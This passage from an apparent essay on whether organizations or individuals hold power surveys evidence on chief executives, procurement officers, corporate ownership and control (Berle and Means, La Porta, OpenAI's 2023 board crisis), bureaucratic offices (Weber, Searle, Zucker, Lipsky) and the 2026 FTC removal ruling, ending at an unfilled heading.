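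But boards choose managers, and a board that wants to expand will hire someone known for expanding. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in 2013 by separating managers' unplanned departures, such as deaths, from the rest. Companies' policies changed no more than usual after unplanned departures, but changed a lot after the others. So part of a manager's apparent personal style may be the board's decision to change course. That part of the power would belong to the directors rather than the chief executive, or to the company if the directors' procedure has the features List and Pettit describe.

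Illness allows a cleaner comparison, because the company keeps the same chief executive and loses only her attention. Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish hospital records to make this comparison. Profitability and investment suffered when chief executives were in hospital, especially in growing and family-controlled firms. The hospitalization of other senior managers did not have similar effects. This is good evidence that chief executives do something their colleagues cannot immediately replace, but weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent departure, when the company has time to adjust.

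Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied countries instead of firms. They compared economic growth before and after 57 national leaders died in office from illness or accident. Growth shifted by more than chance would explain, and a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strong in autocracies and hard to detect in democracies. In List and Spiekermann's terms, growth is robust to a change of leader where a constitution limits what the leader can do, so explanations of growth in those countries can more safely omit who the leader is.

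### Buyers and the organizations they buy for

Studies of leaders provide little evidence about ordinary staff, and few separate the effects of a person from those of an organization as cleanly as Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023). *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* analyses 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. When a school, hospital or ministry wants to buy something, it works with a procurement officer, who may be its own employee or work for an outside agency. They hold an online auction and are legally required to get the lowest price. Officers worked with 5.2 organizations on average, and organizations with 4.8 officers, so the researchers could compare the same hospital's purchases through different officers and the same officer's purchases for different hospitals.

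The data include 65,000 cases in which an organization switched officers. When an organization moved from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best, the prices it paid fell by 18 percent on average, and they rose by a similar amount when it moved the other way. Prices had not been drifting before the switch, so the officers probably caused the change.

The better officers attracted more bidders. In one unsuccessful purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the officer disqualified a supplier for omitting the height of the sole and heel from its application. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. The officer had power over what the orphanage could afford, though not the kind of power a minister has.

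Best and colleagues attribute 21 percent of the variation in prices to officers, 26 percent to organizations and 39 percent to both together. These figures are ratios of standard deviations, so they cannot be compared directly with the CEO effects, which are shares of variance. Squaring them gives shares of variance of about 4 percent for officers, 7 percent for organizations and 15 percent for both. The combined share exceeds the sum of the other two because effective officers tend to work with effective organizations. The separate shares for officers and organizations are lower bounds, since the method compares people and organizations only within groups connected by a chain of shared officers.

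The study also covers a case in which the rule changed and the officials stayed. For part of each year, Russia favored domestic manufacturers of certain goods by paying winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85 percent of their bid. Prices fell by 12 percent where the least effective quarter of officials applied this rule, but by only 0.7 percent where the most effective quarter did. So the rule affected prices, but how much depended heavily on who applied it. At the debt-collection firm, by contrast, the rule has the same effect whether Anna or Ben is on duty.

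### What a share of variance can show

These percentages measure only how much people's effects differed, not how much power they had, because power is a capacity. If every chief executive in the country were equally competent and equally ruthless, the CEO effect would be zero, even though any of them could still close a plant. But a chief executive who ruins a company through incompetence adds to the CEO effect without achieving anything she wanted. Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, so by his definition her contribution shouldn't count.

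How much a chief executive explains also depends on which outcome is measured. Customers, competitors and the weather all affect profit, so even a chief executive with complete control of her company would explain only part of the variation in it. She would explain far more of the variation in which plants the company closes, and perhaps nearly all of the variation in who is given the office next to hers.

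The "organization effect" includes everything that stays the same when one person changes, so it doesn't measure what an organization does over and above its members. In the Russian data, it includes the hospital's purchasing rules, but also its director, storekeeper, budget and distance from suppliers. A reductionist can attribute the 26 percent to colleagues whom the researchers didn't observe separately, while a defender of the non-reductive view can attribute it to the hospital. The study was not designed to decide between these interpretations, and its results are consistent with both.

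Such studies do show whether a given outcome would have been different with someone else in the position. This is useful because both sides in the dispute often guess. Anyone who says that "the orphanage" overpaid for its boots should know that a different officer would probably have paid less, and people who blame a chief executive for a bad year should know how often bad years happen by chance.

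### Results that would favour each view

The reductive account would gain support if outcomes followed people from one organization to another and the organization effect shrank towards zero as researchers accounted for more of the members. The non-reductive view would gain support if an organization kept behaving the same way after all its original members had left, while competitors in the same market behaved differently. The structural view would fit best if firms changed their conduct only when the law or their customers changed.

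Even complete turnover would not be decisive, because recruits learn the existing rules and come to expect others to follow them, so a reductionist could say that the new members had acquired the same power as the old ones. A better test would keep the members and their incentives fixed and change only how the organization combines their judgements. Researchers could give the same boards a series of connected questions, like those about the dangerous plant, and choose at random whether the boards use the premise-based or the conclusion-based procedure. Moen's argument implies that directors who know one another's views and care most about the outcome will vote strategically and reach the same decision either way. If such directors' decisions still varied with the procedure, their wishes would not be enough to explain what the board did.

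## Who controls a company: shareholders, managers or the company itself

A public company, one whose shares anyone can buy, has a formal chain of command. Shareholders elect a board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss her, and she and the other executives run the business. If companies worked this way in practice, then on the reductive account the shareholders would hold the company's power and everyone else would be acting for them.

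Few shareholders attend the annual meeting. Most vote by proxy, meaning they authorize someone else to cast their votes. Management sends out the proxy forms with its own list of candidates for the board, and in most years there are no others. Someone with a hundred shares out of many millions can withhold her vote or sell, but neither is likely to change who runs the company.

### Berle and Means's two hundred companies

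In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the shareholders of most of America's largest companies did not control them, a condition known as the separation of ownership and control. Means had already published the main figures in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

Means thought the word "ownership" covered two different things, interests in a business and powers over it. An owner has interests in a business because she expects to benefit from it, and she usually has powers over it too. But when a child inherits a business, the child has the interests while a guardian has most of the powers. Means called these powers "control". For practical purposes, he treated control as belonging to whoever had "the actual power to select the board of directors", whether through votes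 or through pressure on those who chose.

He then classified the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929, which together held nearly half of all corporate wealth outside finance.

| Type of control | Rough criterion | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | A small group owns at least 80% | 6% | 4% |
| Majority ownership | A small group owns 50% to 80% | 5% | 2% |
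| Legal device | A small investment carries most of the votes | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A small group owns 20% to 50% | 23% | 14% |
| Management control | No known stake above 5% | 44% | 58% |
| In receivership | | 1% | negligible |

Where the largest shareholder held between 5 and 20 percent, Means usually treated control as shared between that shareholder and the managers, and counted half the company under each. He also traced control through chains of companies. If managers controlled one railroad, and that railroad was the dominant shareholder of another, he classed both as under management control.

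The most important legal device was the pyramid. Someone who owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of company B, controls B with little more than a quarter of the investment in it. Each further layer halves that fraction. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than twenty million dollars and used a pyramid to control eight large railroads with combined assets of over two billion. Other promoters sold non-voting shares to the public. A bank controlled Dodge Brothers, a company worth 130 million dollars, through voting shares that cost it less than two and a quarter million.

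Managers can control a company without any special device if its shares are spread among enough small shareholders. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34 percent of it, the twenty largest together owned 2.7 percent, and no director owned as much as 0.1 percent. The managers chose the committee that collected the proxies, and the committee elected the directors, so in effect the managers chose their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

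Such managers were fairly secure, but shareholders did sometimes revolt. The managers of the Childs restaurant chain lost their positions after critics accused them of trying to turn customers into vegetarians. At Standard Oil of Indiana, John D. Rockefeller Jr. owned 14.5 percent and had effectively controlled the company for years when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and kept control of the proxy machinery, so Rockefeller had to canvass the other shareholders at his own expense. He won with 65 percent of the votes cast. Means doubted that a less rich and famous man could have won with the same stake.

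### Owners whom the count may have missed

Means had reasonably reliable information on only about two thirds of the companies. For the rest he relied on newspapers and what he called "street knowledge". Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, reports that social scientists still largely accepted the finding for nearly four decades. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, for example, drew on it to conclude that the capitalist class had broken up and that industrial societies were no longer capitalist.

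In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin re-examined Berle and Means's classification of 200 companies. He pointed out that they had failed to identify any centre of control in nearly half of the companies they listed under management control. By their own criteria, no more than 23 percent of the 200 were clearly under management control. Zeitlin suspected that capitalists were still deeply involved in corporate decisions despite the formal separation of ownership and control. A family can hold its shares through trusts, foundations and other companies, and cousins with different surnames can vote together. In a later study of Chile, Zeitlin and Richard Ratcliff found that tracing kinship gave a more accurate picture of control than looking for a single large stake.

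Studies using newer American data still disagreed about who controlled large companies. Robert Larner found that in 1964 more than 80 percent of the 500 largest manufacturers had no single holding above 10 percent. Zeitlin reanalysed Larner's data with the help of an article in *Fortune* and argued that owners controlled at least 40 percent of the companies. Philip Burch's findings, from a close reading of the business press, imply that the figure could be 60 percent or more. David Kotz counted the shares that banks held in trust for others and concluded that banks might control as many as 40 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies. The samples differ, but not by enough for all the estimates to be right. The estimates depend on how large a stake researchers count as control and how hard they look for owners' relatives.

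Zeitlin's criticism therefore shows that Berle and Means overstated what they knew, but not that owners were in charge. It also does not undermine the reductive account, since a family that secretly controls a company is still a group of people, as its managers are.

People who agree that shares are scattered still disagree about who benefits. As Mizruchi notes, the financial writer Lewis Corey argued in 1930 that scattered shareholding allowed J.P. Morgan's bank to dominate companies it did not own. Morgan's partners needed only some shares, some board seats and a hold over credit. Dahrendorf thought dispersed ownership meant dispersed power, whereas Corey saw an opportunity for whoever was best organized. Corey's inference is safer, because many small owners face the collective action problem that Dowding describes.

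### Large shareholders around the world

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, traced the ownership of the 20 largest public companies in each of 27 rich economies. When another company owned a large block of shares, they looked up that company's owners, and so on until they reached a family, a state or an institution with no large owner of its own. They called a company widely held if no owner found this way controlled more than 20 percent of its votes.

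On that definition, 36 percent of the companies were widely held, families controlled 30 percent and states controlled 18 percent. With a 10 percent threshold, only 24 percent were widely held. Among medium-sized companies, 24 percent were widely held at the higher threshold and 11 percent at the lower. Berle and Means had described the United States and a few similar countries well, since 16 of the 20 largest American companies and all 20 British ones were widely held. Elsewhere, most large companies had an owner who could choose the board.

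Any threshold will misclassify some companies. Peter Munk, the founder, chairman and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, held 79.7 percent of the votes in a holding company that owned 16.3 percent of Barrick. Barrick therefore counted as widely held at the 20 percent threshold, although La Porta and colleagues say that he evidently controlled it. He owned only 7.3 percent of the holding company's capital, equivalent to about 1.2 percent of Barrick's.

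The largest shareholder of the German insurer Allianz, with 25 percent, was Munich Reinsurance, and Allianz owned 25 percent of Munich Reinsurance. Allianz also owned 22.5 percent of Dresdner Bank, which owned another 10 percent of Munich Reinsurance. One could therefore say that Allianz controlled its own controlling shareholder. But somebody has to decide how to vote shares, so this does not show that the company controlled itself. Presumably the managers of Allianz voted its shares in Munich Reinsurance, and the managers of Munich Reinsurance voted its shares in Allianz. This would have made both groups of managers safer from outsiders.

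Even the American exception of diffuse ownership is disputed. In *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, Holderness (2009) studied a representative sample of American public companies, most of them much smaller than the top twenty. He found that 96 percent had at least one blockholder, usually defined as an investor with 5 percent or more, and that a company's blockholders together owned an average of 39 percent of its shares. By some measures, ownership was more concentrated than in other countries. *Diffuse Ownership in the United States* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2007) adds that the result holds after controlling for company size.

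The legal scholars Brian Cheffins and Steven Bank replied that the separation of ownership and control is still the right starting point for the United States. Both sides could be looking at the same companies.

Thirty-nine percent of the votes is a lot if one family holds them, but five unrelated funds with about 8 percent each may want different things. As the example of the three shareholders showed, a block's size is also a poor guide to its power. Villalonga and Amit (2009), in *How Are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?*, found that in big American companies, founding families were the only large shareholders whose control typically exceeded their financial stake, mainly because of extra votes per share, extra board seats and voting agreements.

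### The firm as a set of bargains

Economists came to treat the separation as a cost of delegating. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do work that involves making decisions for her. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes make choices that the principal would not. The agency cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the remaining loss from decisions that go against the principal's interests.

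Suppose a founder owns her whole company. She will not buy a jet that costs $1 million but is worth only $300,000 to her. If she sells 90 percent of the company and goes on running it, the jet costs her only $100,000, so she buys it, and the other shareholders lose $900,000. But if investors expect this, they will pay $900,000 less for their shares. That leaves the founder $700,000 worse off than if they had believed a promise not to buy the jet, so she would pay up to that amount to make the promise credible, for example by accepting an independent auditor.

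On this account, shareholders willingly gave up control in return for a manager's work and a price that reflected the risk. Jensen and Meckling describe the company itself as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus for contracts among individuals. They think it is seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has social responsibilities, because a firm behaves like a market, and nobody supposes that the wheat market has intentions. *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition* traces this definition to American politics in the early 1970s and describes how the two economists used it later in the decade, when they joined the public debate about regulating corporations. That history helps explain why they put the definition so strongly, though it does not make the definition wrong.

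The comparison with the wheat market is the weakest part, because a company has a board that can vote to close a plant and the wheat market has no equivalent. The definition also has trouble with the contracts. Jensen and Meckling describe them as relationships between the legal fiction and the people who supply it with labour, materials and capital, which makes the company a party to every one of them. If every shareholder sold out and every manager resigned, the company would still owe the bank. Means made a similar point about property. Henry Ford could say in ordinary conversation that he owned many factories, but legally they belonged to a company whose shares he and his family held.

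However, owning property and owing money do not by themselves give a company power. The child in Means's example owns a business but can do almost nothing with it. A company could be in the same position, with its directors as guardians, so a reductionist can accept all of the law on corporate property without conceding that a company has power of its own.

### Fund managers, founders and judges

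Funds have largely replaced the small shareholders of 1929. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, and three firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, manage most of the money in such funds. Together they vote roughly a fifth of the shares in a typical large American company. Savers bear the gains and losses, but employees of the fund managers usually decide how to vote. This adds another separation to the one Berle and Means described. Fund managers who dislike a company's management also cannot sell its shares from an index fund for that reason, so they have to rely on voting and persuasion.

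Recent American rules have made it riskier for shareholders to try to persuade managers. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, said that a large investor who pressures managers, for instance by making its votes for directors depend on a change of policy, may lose the right to use the short disclosure form for passive investors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what this meant. In November 2025, the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave shareholders' proposals off the ballot for the coming season, so companies had to make more of these decisions themselves.

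Founders have kept control with the kind of device that Means described. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, she has a majority of the votes once she owns just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 percent. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and casts about 61 percent of the votes, so he would win even if every other shareholder voted against him. In a company like this, it is fairly easy to say who has the power to choose the board.

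Courts and legislators have had to decide how large a stake amounts to control when no shareholder has a majority. In January 2024, a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk, with about 22 percent of Tesla's shares, had controlled the company when its board agreed to his pay package, and she cancelled the package. She relied on his position and his ties to the directors as well as his votes. Delaware's legislature changed the law in March 2025. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the directors now counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and power over management. This threshold affects what shareholders may sue over, but a board may still defer to a chief executive who falls below it. In December 2025, the state's supreme court restored Musk's pay, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.

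Texas went further in 2025 and let companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 percent for anyone who wants to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla, which had moved its legal home to Texas, set its minimum at 3 percent. A stake that size in Tesla is worth tens of billions of dollars, so hardly anyone can now bring such a case against its directors.

### A small fund at ExxonMobil

In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated four candidates for the oil company's twelve-member board. ExxonMobil had lost more than $22 billion the year before, and Engine No. 1 argued that the company's directors knew too little about energy and had no serious plan for a world that burned less oil. Management campaigned hard against the nominees, but three of them won seats.

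Engine No. 1 owned far less of ExxonMobil than Rockefeller had of Standard Oil of Indiana, and it could not have won alone. It won because large pension funds supported it and all three of the big index fund managers voted for some of its candidates. These investors had the power to replace directors all along, but they needed somebody to solve their collective action problem by putting up alternative candidates and paying for a campaign.

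The result refutes the claim that managers of a widely held company can always choose their successors. It is weaker evidence that shareholders control what such a company does. The chief executive, Darren Woods, kept his job, and the new directors were a minority. In 2023, ExxonMobil agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. The following year it sued two investors who had proposed faster cuts in emissions, and they withdrew the proposal. In September 2025, the SEC's staff let the company offer small shareholders a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting until they cancel it. This is a more convenient version of the proxy committee that Means described.

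Calling the winners "shareholders" also wrongly suggests that they are people. BlackRock is a public company, and Vanguard's funds are among its largest shareholders. La Porta and colleagues met the same difficulty when they traced a chain of votes to a widely held bank and could not say whether the company at the bottom of the chain really had an owner. A reductionist has to name the people inside BlackRock who decided how to vote. That is probably possible, but it takes a further argument, because BlackRock's voting policies might themselves be a case of the kind that List and Pettit describe.

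### What it would take to reach the company

All this evidence is about which people control companies. Weak shareholders would not show that the company itself holds the power, because managers may hold it instead, and they are people too. Berle and Means themselves concluded that managers held it, and feared a small group of them who answered to nobody. Tsuk recalls in *From Pluralism to Individualism* that they also ended their book by predicting that the corporation might one day supersede the state. That is a separate worry, and their figures support only the one about managers.

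To show that the company itself holds power, rather than its managers, one would have to show that managers are not free to use the company as they like. Dismissals of chief executives are one place to look for evidence. David James and Michael Soref studied the chief executives who lost their jobs at the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965. According to Mizruchi, the best predictor of a dismissal was a fall in profits the year before, and it made no significant difference whether owners or managers controlled the company. Mizruchi also argues that boards that seem passive for years can still remove a chief executive, and that directors who fail to do so in a crisis risk lawsuits and takeovers. In 1992, the board of General Motors removed Robert Stempel, to general surprise.

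So managers who neglect profit tend to lose their positions, whoever owns the shares. This finding fits shareholder power and structural power at least as well as it fits company power, in which the company has an established aim and removes people who depart from it. Shareholders and lenders want profits too, and a company that loses money for long enough will fail whatever anyone in it wants.

In a more useful case, the company's aim conflicts with the wishes of the people around it. The company's constitution forbids it to sell weapons, but the chief executive signs a very profitable weapons contract. The shareholders are delighted, and the directors privately want to keep both her and the contract. But the lawyers report that the contract breaks the rule, the auditors report that she signed it knowingly, and company policy requires dismissal when both are true, so the directors dismiss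 her. A reductionist would ask whether the directors were simply afraid of being sued. If they were, their decision depended on what judges were prepared to do, and judges are not members of the company. If they had nothing to fear and followed the procedure because that was how the company decided such things, it would be reasonable to say that the company had removed her.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came closer to this test than most companies do. In November 2023, a non-profit board controlled its business, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. The directors' duty was to the organization's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered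 to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of those four directors were off the board.

The directors lost even though they had every formal power they needed. Means's definition of control fits this case well because it includes both votes and pressure on those who choose the board. The employees could exert that pressure together, though hardly any of them could have done so alone, and Microsoft's offer made their threat believable. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. All of this is easy to describe as the power of particular people, some of them outside the organization.

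According to the employees' letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Nearly everyone who worked there disagreed, but this does not show that OpenAI had acquired aims of its own that differed from its written mission and removed the directors for departing from them. That would require some sign that OpenAI would have acted this way even if its staff had wanted something else, and there isn't one. It is also unclear whether Altman had departed from the mission, since a law firm's review in 2024 attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that his conduct had not required it. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint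 the directors. The old board had much the same formal right, and the non-profit will be able to use it only as far as the staff and investors allow.

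## Authority that belongs to offices rather than to people

Three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman left OpenAI's board within days, but the new board had the same legal right to dismiss a chief executive. A directorship is an office, a position whose rights and duties stay the same when its occupant changes. Offices seem to pose a problem for the view that only individual people hold power. A director who resigns keeps her personal abilities but can no longer dismiss anyone, while whoever replaces her can. So perhaps the power was never hers, and she could only use it while she was in office.

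### Weber's officials

Max Weber, who insisted that only individual persons act, also wrote the standard account of offices. In the chapters on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1922), he described an administration in which each official has a defined competence, meaning a fixed set of duties and the authority to carry them out. Higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials follow general written rules and keep files, so a newcomer can take over an unfamiliar case. A superior appoints them, usually for their training, and they receive a salary. Weber thought an elected official fitted the model less well, because he owes his position to the voters rather than to a superior.

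Weber also stressed that officials own neither their positions nor the equipment they use. In France before the Revolution, many judges bought their posts and could leave them to their heirs. A modern judge cannot sell her seat or take the court's files with her when she retires. According to Weber, people who obey such an official owe their obedience to an impersonal set of rules, and only within her official jurisdiction. A shopkeeper can therefore ignore a tax inspector who demands that he paint his house.

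All this makes officials easy to replace, and Weber concluded that a working bureaucracy would serve anyone who gained control of it. An occupying army needs to change only the top officials, because the rest will carry on. The French administration had stayed much the same since Napoleon's First Empire, through several changes of regime. Bismarck had spent decades making Prussian and German ministers dependent on him, and when he left office he was surprised to see them go on working as if a machine part had been replaced.

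These examples support the claim that power can survive a change of people, but they don't favour the non-reductive view. If the French administration served emperors, kings and republics equally well, its goals came from whoever was in charge, as in the firm whose founder decides everything. Weber always put someone at the head of a bureaucracy, so he was not describing what Arendt called rule by nobody.

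Elsewhere Weber was less sure that the person at the top is in control. He compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and said that even the Russian tsar could seldom do anything his bureaucracy opposed. But he explained the officials' power by what they knew and kept secret, which is an explanation in terms of people.

### A king who could not be under age

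Lawyers separated offices from their occupants long before modern bureaucracies existed. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz traced one version of the idea in *The King's Two Bodies* (1957). Edward VI, who became king of England at nine and died at fifteen, had leased out some land belonging to the Duchy of Lancaster. An ordinary landowner could have escaped a lease he had granted as a child, but in the early 1560s English judges held that Edward's lease was binding despite his age. They reasoned that a king has a natural body, which can be young, sick or foolish, and a "body politic", which consists of government and can be none of these things. Lawyers called a king's death his "demise", meaning that the body politic had passed to another natural body.

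In 1642, Parliament used the doctrine to claim the King's authority for raising an army against Charles I. Its supporters could say that they were defending the office against the man. They could not have said this if the king's authority had simply been one of Charles's own attributes, like his height.

Coleman thought that whole organizations had come to be built this way. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), he contrasted social structures made of persons with structures made of positions. A friendship holds between two particular people and ends if one of them dies. At the debt-collection firm, the important relation is between the positions of supervisor and collector, which Anna and Ben occupy for a time. When they leave, they lose the use of the firm's telephones and its list of debtors. Coleman worried that this gives organizations an advantage over people, since a debtor ages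 and runs out of money for lawyers while the firm replaces its staff.

### Powers that exist because people accept them

Neither Coleman nor the Tudor judges explained where the powers of an office come from. The philosopher John Searle gave an explanation in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps people out because it is high. It then decays to a line of stones, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as a boundary and do not cross it. The stones now have what Searle called a status function, which they can perform only because people collectively accept that they have it.

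Searle's formula was that X counts as Y in context C. A piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States, and a person who wins an election and takes an oath counts as president. That status gives the president what Searle called deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. The president can veto a bill because judges, clerks and members of Congress will treat it as vetoed if she refuses to sign it. The formula doesn't require the occupant of an office to be human, and in 2025 Albania's government named an AI system a minister.

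Searle counted people as accepting an institution even if they go along with it only because they are afraid or cannot think of an alternative. He thought that all political power depends on this acceptance and therefore comes from below, although people at the top exercise it. He added that each individual still usually feels powerless, because her own acceptance makes almost no difference. Governments in eastern Europe fell in 1989 when enough people stopped accepting them at about the same time, even though the governments still had their police and weapons.

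Critics pointed out that corporations do not fit Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C" well, because no object or person has to count as the corporation. In California, someone can create a corporation by filing the right document, without any existing thing becoming the corporation. Searle accepted this in *Making the Social World* (2010), but he held that a corporation's powers always end up with actual people, such as its directors, who have those powers because others represent them as having them. He therefore explained how offices come to have powers without concluding that organizations hold them.

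### A title and a point of light

If people accept an office more readily than they accept a person, the officeholder's influence should also last longer. The sociologist Lynne Zucker tested this in the laboratory. In a later review, Zucker (1987) explained that a pattern of action is institutional when it is rule-like and part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular people. An office has both features, which a stranger's advice lacks.

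Lynne Zucker's 1977 experiment, published as *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used an optical illusion. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people asked how far it moved can rely only on their own impressions and what others say. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had used the same illusion in 1961, planting confederates who gave estimates of about 15 inches, compared with about four from people judging alone. They then replaced the members of each group one at a time. The exaggerated estimates persisted after the last confederate left but faded over the next four or five replacements.

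Zucker varied how institutional the setting seemed. Some participants heard only that they would judge the light with another person. Others heard that they belonged to a model organization, in which people might come and go while the work went on. A third group heard the same description, and the experienced member of each pair also had the title "Light Operator". The confederate gave exaggerated estimates in every condition, and Zucker measured how close the participants' estimates in inches came to them.

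She ran three tests. In the first, each participant became the experienced member for a newcomer, who did the same for the next, so she could measure how much of the exaggeration each "generation" passed on. In the second, participants came back later and judged the light again, to see whether they kept to their earlier estimates. In the third, someone tried to change their minds by giving quite different estimates. On all three, the estimates lasted best when they had come from someone holding an office and worst when they had come from someone with no organization or title.

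The experiment is good evidence that a title can add to someone's influence, because the confederate's behaviour was the same throughout. It is weaker evidence about authority in real offices, where people can lose their jobs for disobeying, because nobody in the room had anything at stake in the movement of a light. The model organization also existed only in the instructions, so the estimates lasted because of what participants believed about it, which an individualist can easily accept.

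### Expectations and discretion

For an individualist, an office is a pattern in what people expect of one another. "The inspector can close a restaurant" means that whoever has been appointed by a certain procedure can count on the police, the courts and most restaurant owners to treat her order as binding. The pattern can outlast the people in it, as a language does, because newcomers learn it from those already there. But at any given moment, the power to close the restaurant belongs to the person serving as inspector.

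This reply is convincing within its limits, and the individualist can add that rules never settle everything, so officials always have to use some judgment of their own. The political scientist Michael Lipsky made the best-known case for this in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. A police officer decides whether to arrest a drunk teenager or drive him home. A welfare worker decides how hard to press an applicant for a missing document. Their superiors can rarely watch them, and the rules are often too numerous or too vague to determine what they should do. Lipsky concluded that the decisions and routines of such officials effectively become the policy. If a legislature promises help to all poor families, for example, the help each family gets depends on the official who handles its case.

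Some of Lipsky's evidence, however, is less favourable to individualism. Front-line officials in different cities and professions behave in similar ways. They have more clients than they can serve properly, so they make people wait, sort them into types and favour the cases most likely to turn out well. If a new welfare worker with different ideals soon starts doing the same, her position explains her behaviour much better than her discretion does. That is closer to the structural view than to either of the others.

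Senior officials can use their discretion to change the office itself. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture obtained programmes that politicians had not asked for and sometimes opposed, including parcel post and the federal regulation of food and drugs. Officials in the Department of the Interior mostly failed to do the same. The law gave the first two departments no special right to act on their own. Carpenter argues that some of their bureau chiefs had their own aims and the staff to carry them out, and had earned a good reputation among such varied groups of citizens that politicians found it politically damaging to refuse them.

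Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the Forest Service, was one of these officials. President Taft dismissed him in 1910 after a public quarrel over conservation. Pinchot remained famous and later became governor of Pennsylvania, but he no longer had any say over the national forests, which the Forest Service continued to manage. An individualist can fairly say that the bureau needed people like Pinchot to build its power. But they could not take most of that power with them when they left, because farmers, scientists and members of Congress had come to rely on the bureau.

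### Who holds the powers of the Federal Trade Commission

American judges have recently had to decide whether an agency's power belongs to the agency or to one person above it. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition. It has five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, but the statute let him remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* describes such commissions as outside the ordinary chain of presidential accountability.

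In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any of the faults the statute lists as grounds for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

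President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, for political reasons, and Humphrey died before the Supreme Court ruled the firing unlawful. His heirs could therefore claim his unpaid salary, which was his property, but not his seat, as one would expect from Weber's account of office.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that Congress had given the FTC's powers to the five commissioners. But the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and Roberts counted all of this as executive power, which the Constitution vests in the president. Commissioners, he wrote, "exercise the President's power, not their own", so the president must be free to remove them.

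Part of his argument was about blame, and he quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge of the executive tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Steinbeck's tenant could not find out whom to shoot because he faced the same difficulty in assigning blame. When a single president is in charge, citizens know which person to vote out.

Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that agencies like the FTC exist only because Congress created them, and that the Constitution does not mention a general power to remove officials. In her view, a country can have a single president without giving him unlimited power to fire people. She pointed out that Congress had protected the commissioners to secure "a continuous policy" that would not change with each new president.

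The majority and the dissenters both attach power to offices, but they disagree about which one. The majority places all of the government's executive power in the presidency. This resembles the reductive view because only one person is president at a time, but the power belongs to the office. Roberts's argument would be the same whoever had won the last election, and the power passes to the next president on inauguration day. The dissenters would let Congress give the power to a body whose members vote.

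The case is useful because it changed who controls many agencies without changing the agencies' legal powers. It does not settle the philosophical dispute, because the judges were deciding who may lawfully control the FTC under one country's constitution, and a different constitution could give a different answer.

### The same powers under a new master

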